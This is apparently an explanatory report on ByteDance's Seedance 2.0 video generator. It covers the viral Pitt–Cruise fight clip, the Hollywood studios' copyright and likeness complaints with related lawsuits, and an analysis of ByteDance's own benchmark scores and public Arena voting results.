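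Peterson's suggestion that the clip was marketing has the least support. Robinson's access is unexplained, since he is Irish and Ortutay wrote on 16 February that Seedance 2.0 was available only in China. But The Decoder, a site that covers AI, had reported an early release to a limited group of users, and he may have been one of them or known one. The clip would also have been a reckless advertisement, since within days the MPA was demanding that ByteDance stop.

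### A short prompt and a reference video

Robinson and Peterson could both be right, because a short prompt can come with a reference video. Adobe's *Generate videos with Seedance* explains that users can upload files and refer to them by name in the prompt with an @ sign. A user could write, "The man in @Image1 fights the man in @Image2 on a ruined roof at dusk. Copy the moves and camera from @Video1." The prompt would be only two lines long, but most of what impressed Reese would come from the stuntmen in the video.

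If Robinson did something like this, his sentence was true but badly misleading. Most people took it to mean that he had supplied only text. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ (2026) reported that the footage came from a text prompt. Deseret News reported that Robinson said the tool had generated the scene entirely on its own, which goes further than his post.

The length of a prompt also doesn't indicate how many takes were made. The shots interview *How Ruairi Robinson used AI to dance with death* covers an AI music video that he had made earlier. For that project he entered many text prompts, generated several results from each, kept the good shots and adjusted the prompts that failed. Then he edited the footage, added effects and graded the colour. He may have worked more simply in February, but a filmmaker considering paying for Seedance would want to know how many takes he needed for the fight.

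It is also unclear how the model reproduced the two faces. According to Peterson, Robinson gave it pictures of both stars. ByteDance said in its launch post of 12 February that anyone using a real person's portrait as a reference needs identity verification or prior legal authorisation, so Robinson would have had to get around that rule or use the model before ByteDance enforced it. If he uploaded no pictures, the model must have learned both faces in training, well enough to keep them recognisable through a fast fight. That would probably embarrass ByteDance more, because it couldn't blame a user's upload.

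The performers' objection holds whether or not a stuntman threw the punches. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, chief negotiator of SAG-AFTRA, told The New York Times that studios bound by the union's contracts could not produce such material without the actors' "specific, informed consent".

### Whether Seedance invented the fight

If Robinson typed two lines and uploaded nothing, Seedance determined who swings, how the other man reacts, where the camera goes and when to cut. In that case, a director could get a short action scene without a stunt team or camera crew, and Reese would have good reason to worry about those workers' jobs.

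If Robinson uploaded the stunt footage, a choreographer, two performers and a camera operator had already staged and filmed the fight, and Seedance replaced the faces, clothes and background and probably added the sound. People could still lose work, mainly in visual effects and in building or finding locations, but a filmmaker would need a newly performed fight for each new scene. Some directors might prefer this method because they would keep control of the action.

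There is some evidence that version 2.0 can generate a fight scene from text. ByteDance's launch post includes a sword duel in a bamboo forest, labelled as text-to-video and printed with its prompt. But ByteDance chose the example, and the prompt is more than a hundred words long, with instructions for the camera, the slow motion and the fighters' final positions. It calls for only one clash of blades. In its technical report, *Seedance 2.0*, the company claims strong momentum in combat scenes and says the model can plan a sequence of shots on its own.

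Seedance 2.0 may also rewrite prompts before they reach the video model, as version 1.0 did, in which case Robinson's two lines could have become as detailed as the prompt for the duel. His robot and zombie ninja clips are another hint that Seedance can do more than copy one piece of stunt footage, unless he had other footage for those. So even if Peterson is right about the Pitt and Cruise fight, that wouldn't show that Seedance needs stuntmen.

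### Records that would settle it

Robinson could answer most of these questions with a screenshot of his account history, if it shows the full prompt, any files he uploaded and the number of takes. ByteDance may have the same information on its servers. The original green-screen file, if reliably dated, would show whether the footage is older than the clip.

Repeating the run would also help show whether the clip came from text alone. Seedance lets users set a seed, a number that fixes the starting noise, and Adobe recommends reusing a seed to get similar results. If Robinson used only text, his two-line prompt with the original seed, the same settings and no uploads should produce something very close to the clip.

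Without the seed, a tester could run the prompt twenty times with new random noise each time. If the resulting clips showed good fights from several angles, that would show that Seedance can do what Robinson's audience believed it had done, though not that he made the clip that way. If none of the twenty followed the stuntmen's moves, the match Peterson found would be even harder to attribute to chance.

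This test has become harder to run since February, because ByteDance's later safeguards may cause the model to refuse a prompt that names Pitt and Cruise. A tester could ask for two invented men instead. That would still test the choreography, which is what most filmmakers would be paying for, but it wouldn't show how the model got the stars' faces.

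## The studios' legal demands and ByteDance's response, February to March 2026

By 20 February 2026, eight days after the launch of Seedance 2.0, ByteDance had received cease-and-desist letters from five studios and the MPA. The clip of Pitt and Cruise had started the dispute, but the studios wrote mainly about superheroes, cartoon characters and costumes, which they own, unlike the two actors' faces.

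### The demands of 12 to 20 February

The Motion Picture Association (2026) was the first to object, on the day of the launch. In a short statement that named no films or characters, its chairman, Charles Rivkin, complained of "unauthorized use of U.S. copyrighted works on a massive scale" and told ByteDance to stop at once.

The next day, Disney's outside lawyer, David Singer, wrote to ByteDance's general counsel, John Rogovin, with examples of Seedance videos of Spider-Man, Darth Vader, Grogu (Baby Yoda) and Peter Griffin from *Family Guy*. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Singer accused ByteDance of packaging Seedance with "a pirated library" of Disney characters, which he called a "virtual smash-and-grab". Disney had some reason to think a letter would be enough, because the chatbot company Character.AI had changed its use of Disney's characters after a letter in September 2025, and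 Google had reportedly removed dozens of AI videos after one in December. Disney didn't object to AI video as such, since it had licensed content to OpenAI for Sora and agreed to invest $1 billion in the company.

SAG-AFTRA also issued its statement on 13 February, objecting that Seedance was using its members' voices as well as their likenesses (Ortutay, 2026, *Hollywood groups condemn ByteDance's AI video generator, claiming copyright infringement*). The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition that includes the union, asked the authorities to use "every legal tool at their disposal".

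Paramount wrote to ByteDance on Saturday 14 February. Gabriel Miller, Paramount's head of intellectual property, addressed the letter to ByteDance's chief executive, Liang Rubo, according to MediaNews4U (2026). Miller complained about both Seedance and the image generator Seedream. He named *The Godfather*, *Star Trek* and cartoons such as *Dora the Explorer*, *South Park*, *Avatar: The Last Airbender*, *SpongeBob SquarePants* and *Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles*, according to TheWrap's *Paramount Insists ByteDance Stop Use of Copyrighted Material to Train AI Models*.

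Warner Bros. Discovery and Netflix followed on 17 February. In Warner's letter, Wayne Smith, a senior Warner lawyer, told Rogovin, the studio's former general counsel, that ByteDance was infringing "the very same properties you spent many years protecting", as quoted in TheWrap's *Warner Bros. Condemns ByteDance AI Videos of DC Superheroes, ‘Game of Thrones’*. These included Superman, Batman and *Game of Thrones*. The Decoder's *Warner Bros. says Bytedance deliberately trained Seedance on its characters* reports that users had also been making clips from *Harry Potter* and *The Lord of the Rings*.

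Netflix was the first studio to threaten "immediate litigation". Its director of litigation, Mindy LeMoine, called Seedance a "high-speed piracy engine" and cited *Stranger Things*, *KPop Demon Hunters*, *Squid Game* and *Bridgerton*, including a silver gown that one *Bridgerton* character wears. TheWrap's *Netflix Slams ByteDance’s Seedance 2.0 as a ‘High-Speed Piracy Engine’* reports that she wanted ByteDance to stop generating such material, remove what was already online, identify every infringement and cut off access through other companies. She also accused ByteDance of treating Netflix's property as "public domain clip art", a phrase Disney's lawyer had used four days earlier.

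Sony wrote to ByteDance on 18 February about *Breaking Bad* and the animated *Spider-Verse* films, according to ANI's *Sony Pictures joins protest against Seedance 2.0* (2026). ByteDance had already promised safeguards, and Sony's general counsel, Jill Ratner, warned that the studio would not tolerate "delayed or half-baked measures", as TheWrap's *Sony Joins Hollywood’s Cease-and-Desist Barrage Against ByteDance* reported.

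The MPA sent its own letter on 20 February, its first to a major AI firm. In it, the MPA called the infringement a "feature, not a bug", according to Davies in *Hollywood studios escalate dispute over ByteDance's 'pervasive copyright infringement'*. Axios reported that the MPA gave ByteDance until 27 February to confirm in writing what it had done.

Five of the MPA's seven members sent letters to ByteDance, so accounts that say every major studio did are slightly wrong. Universal and Amazon, which owns MGM, don't appear to have sent their own, although the MPA wrote on behalf of all its members. Universal evidently cared about the issue, since it was already suing two other AI companies.

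### ByteDance's promise and the delayed release

ByteDance responded on 16 February, after the letters from Disney and Paramount but before the other letters. The Associated Press dated the statement to the 15th, probably because of time zones. The company said it respected intellectual property, had "heard the concerns" and was strengthening its safeguards to prevent unauthorised use of intellectual property and likenesses "by users". It didn't say what the new safeguards would be.

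Smith, at Warner, called this "a promising indication that we may resolve this dispute business to business", but asked why ByteDance had launched without guardrails that it could apparently add so quickly. The Decoder's *Hollywood's MPA calls Bytedance's Seedance 2.0 a machine built for "systemic infringement"* (2026) reports that Warner saw a familiar pattern, in which AI companies use infringing clips as publicity and add protections once lawyers complain. Warner may be right, but the speed of ByteDance's promise is poor evidence for it. A company can block a list of famous names in a day, and users can get around the list almost as fast by describing the character instead.

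The MPA replied in its letter that it needed "far more than general statements", because it was still finding infringing videos on social media. Some of those videos may have dated from before ByteDance added its new safeguards, so they don't show that the safeguards had failed. Better evidence comes from a test of 15 models published in October 2026 by VN.ai, a start-up that checks AI models for copyright problems. Seedance 2.5 had improved noticeably since the studios' letters, according to Фильм Про's *Midjourney возглавила антирейтинг нейросетей по нарушению авторских прав голливудских студий*, but it still sometimes produced protected characters. So did the other 14 models, even when the prompt didn't name the character.

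The dispute also seems to have delayed the release of Seedance 2.0. ByteDance had planned to open the model's API on 24 February, and The Decoder mentioned rumours that the copyright complaints were holding it up. Osawa and Liu reported that ByteDance then suspended the global launch. Tech Jack Solutions' *ByteDance Suspends Seedance 2.0 Global Launch After Hollywood Copyright Action*, which relies on a Reuters report, attributes the suspension to the MPA's letter. That is plausible, though ByteDance had received five other letters by then and may have needed time to build the filters it had promised.

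On 17 March two members of the Senate Judiciary Committee, Democrat Peter Welch and Republican Marsha Blackburn, wrote to Liang that ByteDance should shut Seedance 2.0 down immediately and remove unlicensed works from its data. They called its promises "a delay tactic". *Welch, Blackburn, Urge ByteDance to Immediately Shut Down ‘Seedance 2.0’* (2026), from Welch's office, quotes their examples, which include a rewritten ending of *Stranger Things*, a battle between Thanos and Superman on Mars, and a near copy of a shot from the racing film *F1*. A user claimed to have made the *F1* copy for nine cents.

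Senators Welch and Blackburn had no power to order ByteDance to withdraw Seedance, and the company launched it in the United States that spring. The senators have also reintroduced the TRAIN Act, a bill to help musicians, artists and writers go to court if AI companies train on their work.

### The suits against Midjourney and MiniMax

The studios' letters are only accusations, and the best guide to how a court might treat them is a pair of suits by Disney, Universal and Warner, both pending in the federal court for the Central District of California. Bloomberg Government's *Disney’s Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation* (2025) observed that most earlier suits against AI developers focused on training, whereas the studios put more weight on the pictures and videos the models produce.

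Disney and Universal sued Midjourney, an American image-generator company, in June 2025, and Warner followed that September. The two sides are still exchanging evidence. On 29 September 2026 a magistrate judge approved a protocol under which Midjourney must hand over a complete copy of the images and videos it used to train its video model and versions 4 to 8 of its image model. The data will go into cloud storage controlled by the studios' lawyers and experts. A named person must also swear that Midjourney has left nothing out, and the studios can question that person under oath. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026) reported in mid-October that Midjourney's request for judgment on the contributory infringement claim was still pending.

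MiniMax is the Shanghai company behind Hailuo, a video generator advertised as a "Hollywood studio in your pocket". The studios sued MiniMax on 16 September 2025, according to Axios' *Disney, NBCU, WBD sue Chinese AI firm MiniMax* (2025). On 22 May 2026 the judge refused to dismiss the case, according to Bloomberg Government's *Disney’s Copyright Suit Against Chinese AI Developer Advances* (2026). The studios' claims over training, output and encouraging users to infringe all survived. At this stage a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and decides whether the alleged conduct would break the law, so MiniMax can still win.

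### Copying works to train the model

Every letter that the press described in detail combined several complaints. For the complaint about training, a studio would have to prove that it owns the works and that ByteDance copied them while building Seedance.

Seedance's output is indirect evidence of what ByteDance trained it on. Miller called it "self-evident" that ByteDance had trained on Paramount's works, and a model could hardly generate SpongeBob without images of him in its training data. But those images could have come from trailers, fan art or photographs of toys rather than the episodes, and a court would want to know which works ByteDance copied. That information is in ByteDance's files, and the Midjourney protocol is a good example of what the studios could ask for.

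ByteDance's main defence would probably be fair use, the American rule that allows some copying without permission. Courts consider the purpose of the use, the nature of the original work, how much the defendant took, and the effect on the market for the original. Midjourney relies on the same defence. LeMoine anticipated a fair use defence in her letter, arguing that the rule does not protect "a competing commercial product, especially one that regurgitates the original", according to Briefly's *Read Netflix's legal letter to ByteDance over a viral AI video tool*.

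The effect on the market may be the studios' best argument. ByteDance wants to sell Seedance to filmmakers, and Disney's deal with OpenAI suggests there is a market for licences that ByteDance didn't buy. ByteDance could answer that the model learns from films how light falls and how people move, which nobody owns, and that most users don't ask for Spider-Man, but this answer gets weaker each time the model generates the character.

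Midjourney has also tried to use the studios' own AI work against them. It wants their internal documents, including any on AI tools for storyboards, arguing that everyone in the industry trains on unlicensed material. A judge had limited the request to AI work meant for consumers, and *Midjourney* (Сизов, 2026) describes the company's attempt to lift that limit. The studios' lead lawyer, David Singer, who also wrote to ByteDance for Disney, called the request a fishing expedition. ByteDance could make a similar request, which might be more awkward for the studios if Kuwahara is right that many of them let people use Seedance without approving it.

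### Producing protected characters

To prove the complaint about output, a studio would have to show that copyright protects the character and that the generated version is substantially similar to it. The first is easy to show for Darth Vader, because copyright protects sufficiently distinctive characters separately from the films they appear in. The judge in the MiniMax case accepted that the studios had identified dozens of such characters. Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026) summarises the ruling.

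Who made the copy is less clear. ByteDance implied that users had when it promised to prevent misuse "by users". Smith wrote that the users "are not the ones at the root cause", and the MPA also rejected ByteDance's account.

ByteDance's liability could depend heavily on what the user gave the model. If someone uploads a picture of Batman as a reference, Seedance is a little like a photocopier, and courts don't usually hold a photocopier's owner liable for what customers copy. But if someone types "a masked vigilante on a rooftop" and gets Batman, the character must have come from the model. The studios make this argument against Midjourney, alleging that it produces their characters from prompts that don't identify them, according to Sterne Kessler's *The Media Empire Strikes Back*. Against MiniMax, they pointed to costumes and backgrounds that users hadn't requested.

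If a court decided that the user had made the copy, the user would be liable, even without meaning to copy anything. ByteDance might then be liable for the user's infringement in one of the two ways set out in Loeb & Loeb's *Eight Mile Style LLC et al. v. Meta Platforms Inc. et al* (2026). Vicarious liability applies to a company that could have stopped the infringement and profited directly from it, and contributory liability applies to one that deliberately helped.

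The Supreme Court made contributory liability harder to prove in March 2026, a few weeks after the studios wrote to ByteDance. In *Cox v. Sony*, a case about an internet provider whose customers shared pirated music, the Court required plaintiffs to show that a provider intended the infringement, either by encouraging it or by tailoring the service to it. Midjourney, which Disney and Warner are suing for copyright infringement, argues that a service isn't liable merely because some customers misuse it, according to MLex's *Midjourney moves for judgment against Disney, Warner's US copyright claims* (2026). Disney and Warner reply that *Cox* still allows claims over intentional promotion of infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*.

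ByteDance could say that Seedance, like an internet connection, has countless lawful uses. The chipmaker Nvidia tried that defence for its AI development software and failed to get a contributory infringement claim dismissed. Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* explains that the software allegedly included small programs for downloading a particular dataset that contained copyrighted books. The judge looked at those programs rather than the software as a whole.

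MiniMax had advertised Hailuo with the studios' characters and paid Instagram users to do the same, and the judge thought this was enough for a claim that it had induced infringement. The closest parallel in the letters to ByteDance is LeMoine's minor allegation that ByteDance had promoted *Bridgerton* clips with the tag #Bridgerton on official accounts, including one belonging to BytePlus. In court this could help Netflix more than the phrase about a piracy engine, although a few tagged posts are far less than an advertising campaign.

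Another defence from the MiniMax case would probably help ByteDance less. MiniMax's Singapore affiliate argued that clips made by the studios' lawyers proved nothing, because a copyright owner can't infringe its own copyright. The studios had made 52 of these clips, according to AI Law Wiki's *Disney Enterprises v MiniMax*, and had also found clips posted by ordinary users on Instagram and Reddit. The judge was willing to rely on the lawyers' samples. In ByteDance's case, Disney and the MPA started from videos the public had already posted.

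Guardrails can also affect whether infringement is judged wilful, which can cost an infringer up to $150,000 per work in the United States. The studios argued that MiniMax was wilfully blind because it filtered violence but not their characters, and Disney called ByteDance's conduct "willful". ByteDance's promise of filters, made within four days of the launch, may have been a legal precaution as well as a courtesy.

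### Using performers' likenesses

Pitt and Cruise would have a separate claim under state law. In California, a performer generally has to prove that the defendant used his identity for its own advantage, without his consent, and that this harmed him. He doesn't need to own a film or show that ByteDance trained on one.

A group of musicians has tried this route against the AI music company Suno. Their amended complaint of November 2026 contains no copyright claims and relies on the right of publicity (the right to control the use of one's likeness) and an Illinois biometric data law, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Creative & media*.

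Pitt and Cruise are recognisable and evidently didn't consent, so a dispute would be about who used their faces and why. Robinson chose them and posted the clip. ByteDance could point to its rule that users need authorisation to use a real person's portrait, and Robinson could say that the clip was a joke, which free-speech law often protects. The actors would have a stronger case against ByteDance if it had used the clip to advertise Seedance, or if the model had produced their faces without a user uploading a picture of them.

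### Suing a company based in China

An American plaintiff must formally deliver the complaint to the defendant before the case can proceed. For a company in China, this normally means going through the Chinese authorities under the Hague Service Convention, an international treaty. The studios told the court that delivery to MiniMax and its affiliates might take eight to 24 months, according to Bloomberg Government's *Disney, Warner Urge Judge Against Tossing AI-Copyright Lawsuit* (2025). The judge had threatened to dismiss the suit. A federal appeals court in New York ruled in *Smart Study Co., LTD v. Shenzhenshixindajixieyouxiangongsi* (Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center) that the treaty does not allow delivery by email to defendants in China, though courts in California don't have to follow that ruling.

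MiniMax's American lawyers agreed to accept the complaint, about five and a half months after the studios filed it. ByteDance would be easier to serve. In another case, the plaintiffs delivered their complaint to ByteDance's office in Sacramento, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Disney v. Minimax case marches on as Disney served Quinn Emanuel attorneys* (2026). Midpage's *Beijing Meishe Network Technology Co* shows that ByteDance's parent company and its American subsidiary were already defending a copyright suit over software in an American court.

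The court also needs jurisdiction over the defendant. For MiniMax, an application to register its name as a US trademark was enough at this early stage. ByteDance has offices and staff in the United States, but its American subsidiary could argue that it didn't train or run Seedance. The plaintiffs would then have to bring the companies that did into the case.

Geography could help ByteDance more on the substance. American copyright law generally covers copying in the United States, and ByteDance may have done all the training elsewhere. It also wasn't offering Seedance to Americans in February. The copyright lawyer Aaron Moss, quoted in PetaPixel's *Hollywood is Freaking Out*, asked whether American law could "meaningfully reach it". Every American customer since then has weakened that defence for the videos Seedance generates, so selling to Hollywood increased ByteDance's legal risk. If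 ByteDance trained the model abroad, that remains a separate problem for the studios. Chinese law also forbids companies from giving data stored in China to a foreign court without official approval, which could make an order like the one against Midjourney very hard to enforce.

If the studios won damages, they could collect against the stake ByteDance still has in TikTok's American business. ByteDance also would not want to lose access to the Hollywood customers it is courting.

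### Whether anyone has sued ByteDance over Seedance

As of 6 March 2026, there had been no notable lawsuit over Seedance 2.0, according to the European Commission IP Helpdesk's *Seedance 2.0 sparks a backlash in the film studio industry* (2026). Netflix had threatened immediate litigation more than two weeks earlier. The MPA's August agreement with ByteDance probably made MPA members less likely to sue.

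YouTube creators led by Ted Entertainment have sued ByteDance, though coverage of the case doesn't connect it to Seedance. They accuse the company of bypassing YouTube's technical controls on access to videos, which the 1998 Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids. In its motion to dismiss, ByteDance (2026) argued that the creators lacked standing to bring this claim, the only one in their complaint. The creators then amended the complaint, and Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley found the amended version sufficient, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Ted Entertainment v. Bytedance*. Another judge let a similar claim against Apple go ahead.

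The creators have to prove that ByteDance bypassed YouTube's controls to get their videos. Unlike the studios, they don't have to find a generated clip that resembles their videos or argue about whether ByteDance or a user made it.

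## How realistic the output is: the test results of spring 2026

ByteDance was offering Hollywood low prices and realistic footage. In spring 2026, the evidence for that realism came mainly from ByteDance's own test and from public votes comparing clips from unnamed models. Seedance 2.0 came first in ByteDance's test. In the public votes, it finished ahead of Google's and OpenAI's models, but Alibaba's HappyHorse matched or beat it in several rankings.

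### ByteDance's own test

ByteDance developed its test, SeedVideoBench 2.0, with experts from the media industry and published the results in *Seedance 2.0*. The test has three kinds of task. In text-to-video, the model gets only a written prompt. In image-to-video, it has to animate a given picture. In reference-to-video, it has to follow uploaded images, clips or sounds, or edit existing footage.

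Most scores run from 1 to 5. Text-to-video gets six scores, three for the picture and three for the sound. ByteDance used software for the more objective measures, such as the stability of motion, and had people from advertising and game production judge matters of taste blind. The report doesn't make clear how much of the motion score came from software rather than people.

| Text-to-video, average score | Seedance 2.0 | Kling 3.0 | Sora 2 Pro | Veo 3.1 |
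|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion | 3.75 | 3.10 | 2.69 | 2.73 |
| Picture follows the prompt | 3.43 | 2.78 | 2.81 | 2.59 |
| Aesthetics | 3.67 | 3.36 | 2.82 | 2.88 |
| Audio quality | 3.63 | 2.74 | 2.76 | 2.62 |
| Sound matches picture | 3.75 | 2.78 | 2.65 | 2.54 |
| Sound follows the prompt | 3.56 | 2.54 | 2.92 | 2.24 |

Seedance's narrowest lead was in aesthetics, where Kling 3.0 was 0.31 behind, so a still frame from Kling might have looked nearly as good. Seedance's lead was larger for motion and larger still for sound.

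ByteDance doesn't state how many clips it scored, but the percentages in its tables suggest 326 picture scores each for Seedance and Kling 3.0, 315 for Sora and 289 for Veo. Samples of that size are large enough that the overall gaps in motion are unlikely to be due to chance. The report also divides the results into 30 categories, with an average of about 11 scores in each. Small differences between categories mean very little, because changing a single score by one point moves a category's average by about 0.09.

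The missing scores for Sora and Veo may come from prompts that those models refused or failed to complete. If ByteDance had counted them as zeros, Veo's average for motion would have dropped from 2.73 to 2.42, so leaving them out helped the rivals. ByteDance may not have left out every failure, though. An older model, Kling 2.6, averaged 0.56 for following prompts about animal sounds, which is possible on a scale that starts at 1 only if some clips got zero.

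### Usable and satisfactory clips

ByteDance counts a clip as usable if it scores 3 or more and as satisfactory if it scores 4 or more. For motion, 97.55% of Seedance's text-to-video clips were usable and 67.18% were satisfactory. About 10% scored 5.

The comparison depends heavily on the threshold. Kling 3.0 was not far behind on usable motion, at 82.82% of clips, but its motion was satisfactory in only 28.22%. Sora 2 Pro and Veo 3.1 both had usable motion in about two thirds of their clips and satisfactory motion in about 7%.

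For a film, the satisfied rate is probably the better guide, since a shot that merely passes will stand out beside a good one. But even a score of 4 doesn't mean a cinematographer would accept the shot, because the scale is ByteDance's own and the outside raters the company mentions came from advertising and games.

Each rate also covers only one quality, while a filmmaker needs a clip that is good in every respect. Seedance's usable rates for the picture were 97.55% for motion, 84.97% for following the prompt and 96.32% for aesthetics. At worst, a different set of clips failed each time, and the share that passed all three was

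$$1 - (0.0245 + 0.1503 + 0.0368) \approx 0.79$$

If the same clips failed every time, the share was 85%, the highest possible. The true figure must therefore lie between 79% and 85%, which is still high. The share of clips that were satisfactory on all three qualities is much less certain. It cannot be more than about half, because only 51.23% were satisfactory at following the prompt, and it could be much lower.

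Seedance did worse starting from a picture, as many filmmakers do, than from text alone. In image-to-video, 87.05% of its clips had usable motion, but only 43.88% had satisfactory motion. If each run is independent, a filmmaker would need about 2.3 runs on average to get a clip with satisfactory motion, compared with 1.5 from text. With Kling 3.0, where 12% of clips had satisfactory motion, the average would be more than eight.

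In the reference tasks, Seedance averaged 3.24 for motion, against 2.36 for Kling 3.0, and 3.03 for resemblance to the reference material, against 2.37 for Kling. Seedance's resemblance score is barely above the threshold for usable, which matters a great deal to anyone who needs the same character in every shot.

### Fights, physics and camera moves

Seedance was unusually good at combat with visual effects, the sort of scene that made it famous. It scored 3.63 for motion on image-to-video prompts of this kind, compared with 2.25 for Kling 3.0. It also did well with faces, scoring 4.00 for motion on text prompts about emotion and expression, though Kling also did fairly well at 3.64.

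Seedance was less convincing with ordinary physics. For everyday physical reactions in image-to-video, its motion averaged 2.87, slightly ahead of Kling but below the usable line. A director might get a convincing sword fight but an unconvincing shot of a character putting down a cup. Scenes in which a group moves together were also hard for every model, and Seedance and Kling tied on these at 3.29 in text-to-video.

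Seedance scored 3.77 for motion when text prompts asked for advanced camera movement, but only 2.71, the same as Kling, when it started from a picture. Starting from a picture may be harder because the picture fixes the first frame and the model has to invent everything that comes into view afterwards. Sora 2 Pro followed framing instructions better, scoring 3.50 to Seedance's 3.13. All of these categories are small, so the 1.38-point gap in combat scenes is more reliable than the 0.37-point gap in framing.

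ByteDance also lists faults that the averages can hide: slight deformations, implausible motion in unusual cases, fine visual noise and distorted sound. It admits the model has trouble reproducing lettering accurately. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* includes "hyper-realism" among the limitations ByteDance flagged. It is unclear whether this means the footage isn't realistic enough or looks too polished to be real.

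### The study with real footage

ByteDance also ran a study that tested its sales pitch directly, in which evaluators tried to tell Seedance 2.0's output from real video. If they had been right only about half the time, as they would be by guessing, ByteDance could have told Hollywood studios that experts couldn't spot the difference.

*Seedance 2.0* gives no result for this study. It mentions only that ByteDance used the findings to tune the model's aesthetics, so the evaluators presumably noticed something worth fixing. Because ByteDance published dozens of other scores, nearly all flattering, the missing result is mild evidence that people could usually tell.

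For *TREND-10K* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), outside researchers had more than 180 students rate 10,000 videos, including real ones and ones made by generators such as Seedance, Sora, Veo and Kling. At least 15 students rated each video on its technical quality, its aesthetics and how strongly it looked AI-generated. The students agreed more about signs of AI (0.677) than about aesthetics (0.586), on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

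Jia and colleagues wanted to train software to predict such ratings, so they pooled the generators' videos and did not rank the models. Applying the same method to a few hundred Seedance clips mixed with real film footage would produce the number that ByteDance left out.

### The public vote on Arena

Arena, formerly LMArena, is a website started by researchers from the University of California, Berkeley. Users compare two clips from anonymous models and vote for the better one, and Arena turns the votes into a score for each model. On 8 April 2026, Seedance 2.0 led the text-to-video ranking with a score of 1450, and a 1080p version of Google's Veo 3.1 was second with 1371.

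The gap between two scores predicts how often one model will beat the other. If $d$ is the gap, the leader's expected share of wins is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

With a 79-point lead, Seedance should win about 61% of comparisons with Veo 3.1 ($1/(1+10^{-79/400}) \approx 0.61$). In image-to-video, Seedance led xAI's Grok Imagine by 29 points, so it should win only about 54% of those comparisons.

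Seedance's text-to-video score came from 2,702 votes, and Arena marked it as preliminary. The margin of error was 15 points for Seedance and 16 for Veo, which makes it about 22 points for the gap between them. The real lead was therefore probably between 57 and 101 points, equivalent to winning 58% to 64% of comparisons.

Arena gave Seedance a "rank spread" of 1 to 1, meaning that first place was the only plausible rank given the margins of error. ByteDance took this as a sign that the model was consistently best across different qualities. That reads slightly too much into the result, because Arena's voters make a single overall choice and don't rate qualities separately.

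ByteDance has a stronger argument in pointing out that Seedance won at 720p against rivals at 1080p, which suggests that voters noticed motion and coherence more than resolution. Veo's results fit this, since its 1080p version scored 1371 and another version scored 1369. However, people vote on a website, and missing detail would be easier to see on a cinema screen.

ByteDance also kept its lead after many more votes. On 6 March, before Seedance 2.0 entered the ranking, Google was first with a score of 1381, according to Arena (2026), and ByteDance had no model in the top twelve. By 12 May, ByteDance had a score of 1457 from 22,185 votes, about eight times as many as in April, with a margin of only 9 points. Google's best model scored 1372, almost exactly the same as Veo had earlier.

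By then, Alibaba had replaced Google as ByteDance's closest rival. Its HappyHorse-1.0 had appeared on the public rankings in early April, while still in a closed test, and by 12 May Alibaba was only 22 points behind ByteDance on Arena. On Artificial Analysis, which runs similar blind votes, HappyHorse led three of the four categories in spring, while Seedance led the fourth, image-to-video with sound, by 14 points. In a snapshot of Artificial Analysis' *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)*, the two models tied at 1,211, more than 110 points ahead of every other model.

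| Public vote | Seedance 2.0 | Strongest rival | Seedance's expected share of wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, text-to-video, 8 April | 1450 | Veo 3.1, 1371 | 61% |
| Arena, image-to-video, 8 April | 1449 | Grok Imagine, 1420 | 54% |
| Arena, text-to-video, 12 May | 1457 | Alibaba, 1435 | 53% |
| Artificial Analysis, text-to-video with sound | 1,211 | HappyHorse-1.0, 1,211 | 50% |

Each site calculates scores from its own votes and set of models, so only the gaps within a row are meaningful. In spring, an American filmmaker could reasonably believe that Seedance was better than anything from Google or OpenAI, but HappyHorse was about as good as Seedance.

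### How far to trust each result

ByteDance had a product to sell, and it chose the prompts and the raters for its own test. Blind judging prevents raters from favouring a name, but it can't correct for prompts that happen to suit one model. ByteDance had also trained earlier versions of Seedance on human judgements of motion, appearance and fidelity to the prompt. If it did the same for version 2.0, as seems likely, it had trained the model to do well on much the same criteria as the test used.

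There are also signs that the test was fair. ByteDance's previous model, Seedance 1.5, had the lowest motion score of the six models in the text-to-video test, at 2.39. ByteDance also reports losses, including one to Kling O1 at following editing instructions. The most serious gap is that HappyHorse, the strongest rival in the public votes, is missing from every table. It may have come out too late to be included.

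Independent votes on Arena confirm that Seedance 2.0 beat Veo and Sora, but not the rest of ByteDance's ranking. ByteDance's test put Kling 3.0 well ahead of Veo 3.1 on motion, aesthetics and sound, whereas voters on Artificial Analysis effectively tied them, scoring the best version of Kling 3.0 at 1,099 and Veo at 1,094. Ordinary voters may care less about the qualities ByteDance's raters marked, or ByteDance's prompts may have suited Kling.

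IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese technology site's weekly summary of Arena's results, warns that the votes reflect preference rather than tested ability. The votes also concern single short clips. Someone who votes for Seedance after watching the lighthouse keeper climb her stairs would never see the next shot, in which the torn pocket might have moved to the other side of her coat. Film editors need such details to stay consistent between shots, and a model could win every vote on Arena and still be bad at keeping them consistent.

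### Independent tests with set scenes

Some independent testers have set tasks closer to film-making. In *AI video supertest*, dantaylorwatt gave 15 models, including Seedance, five challenges. One required a delivery scooter to stop at a red light in a plausible version of the city of Bath, with lettering that stayed accurate while the camera moved. The task is well chosen because it combines physics, a real place and text, and viewers can easily spot mistakes in any of them.

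In November 2026 DoNews' *实测｜想做AI视频，不知道用哪款模型？* compared Seedance 2.5 with three Chinese rivals, Kling 4.0, Vidu Q4 Preview and Wan 3.0. The aim was to find which model most reliably produced a usable clip, with failed attempts counted against it. To test physics, the tester scripted a martial-arts fight between two women in a modern office, timed to the second, with a thrown stack of folders and paper bursting into the air. According to the article, fights are where AI footage is easiest to recognize, because the blows look soft and have no force behind them. That makes ByteDance's high scores for combat in its own test more impressive, if other tests confirm them.

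The same article lists complaints from daily users of these models. A character's face changed from one shot to the next, noodles twisted unnaturally when lifted with chopsticks, and Chinese shop signs turned into gibberish. These complaints are about AI video in general, not just Seedance, but they came more than half a year after the spring results and match the faults ByteDance had admitted.

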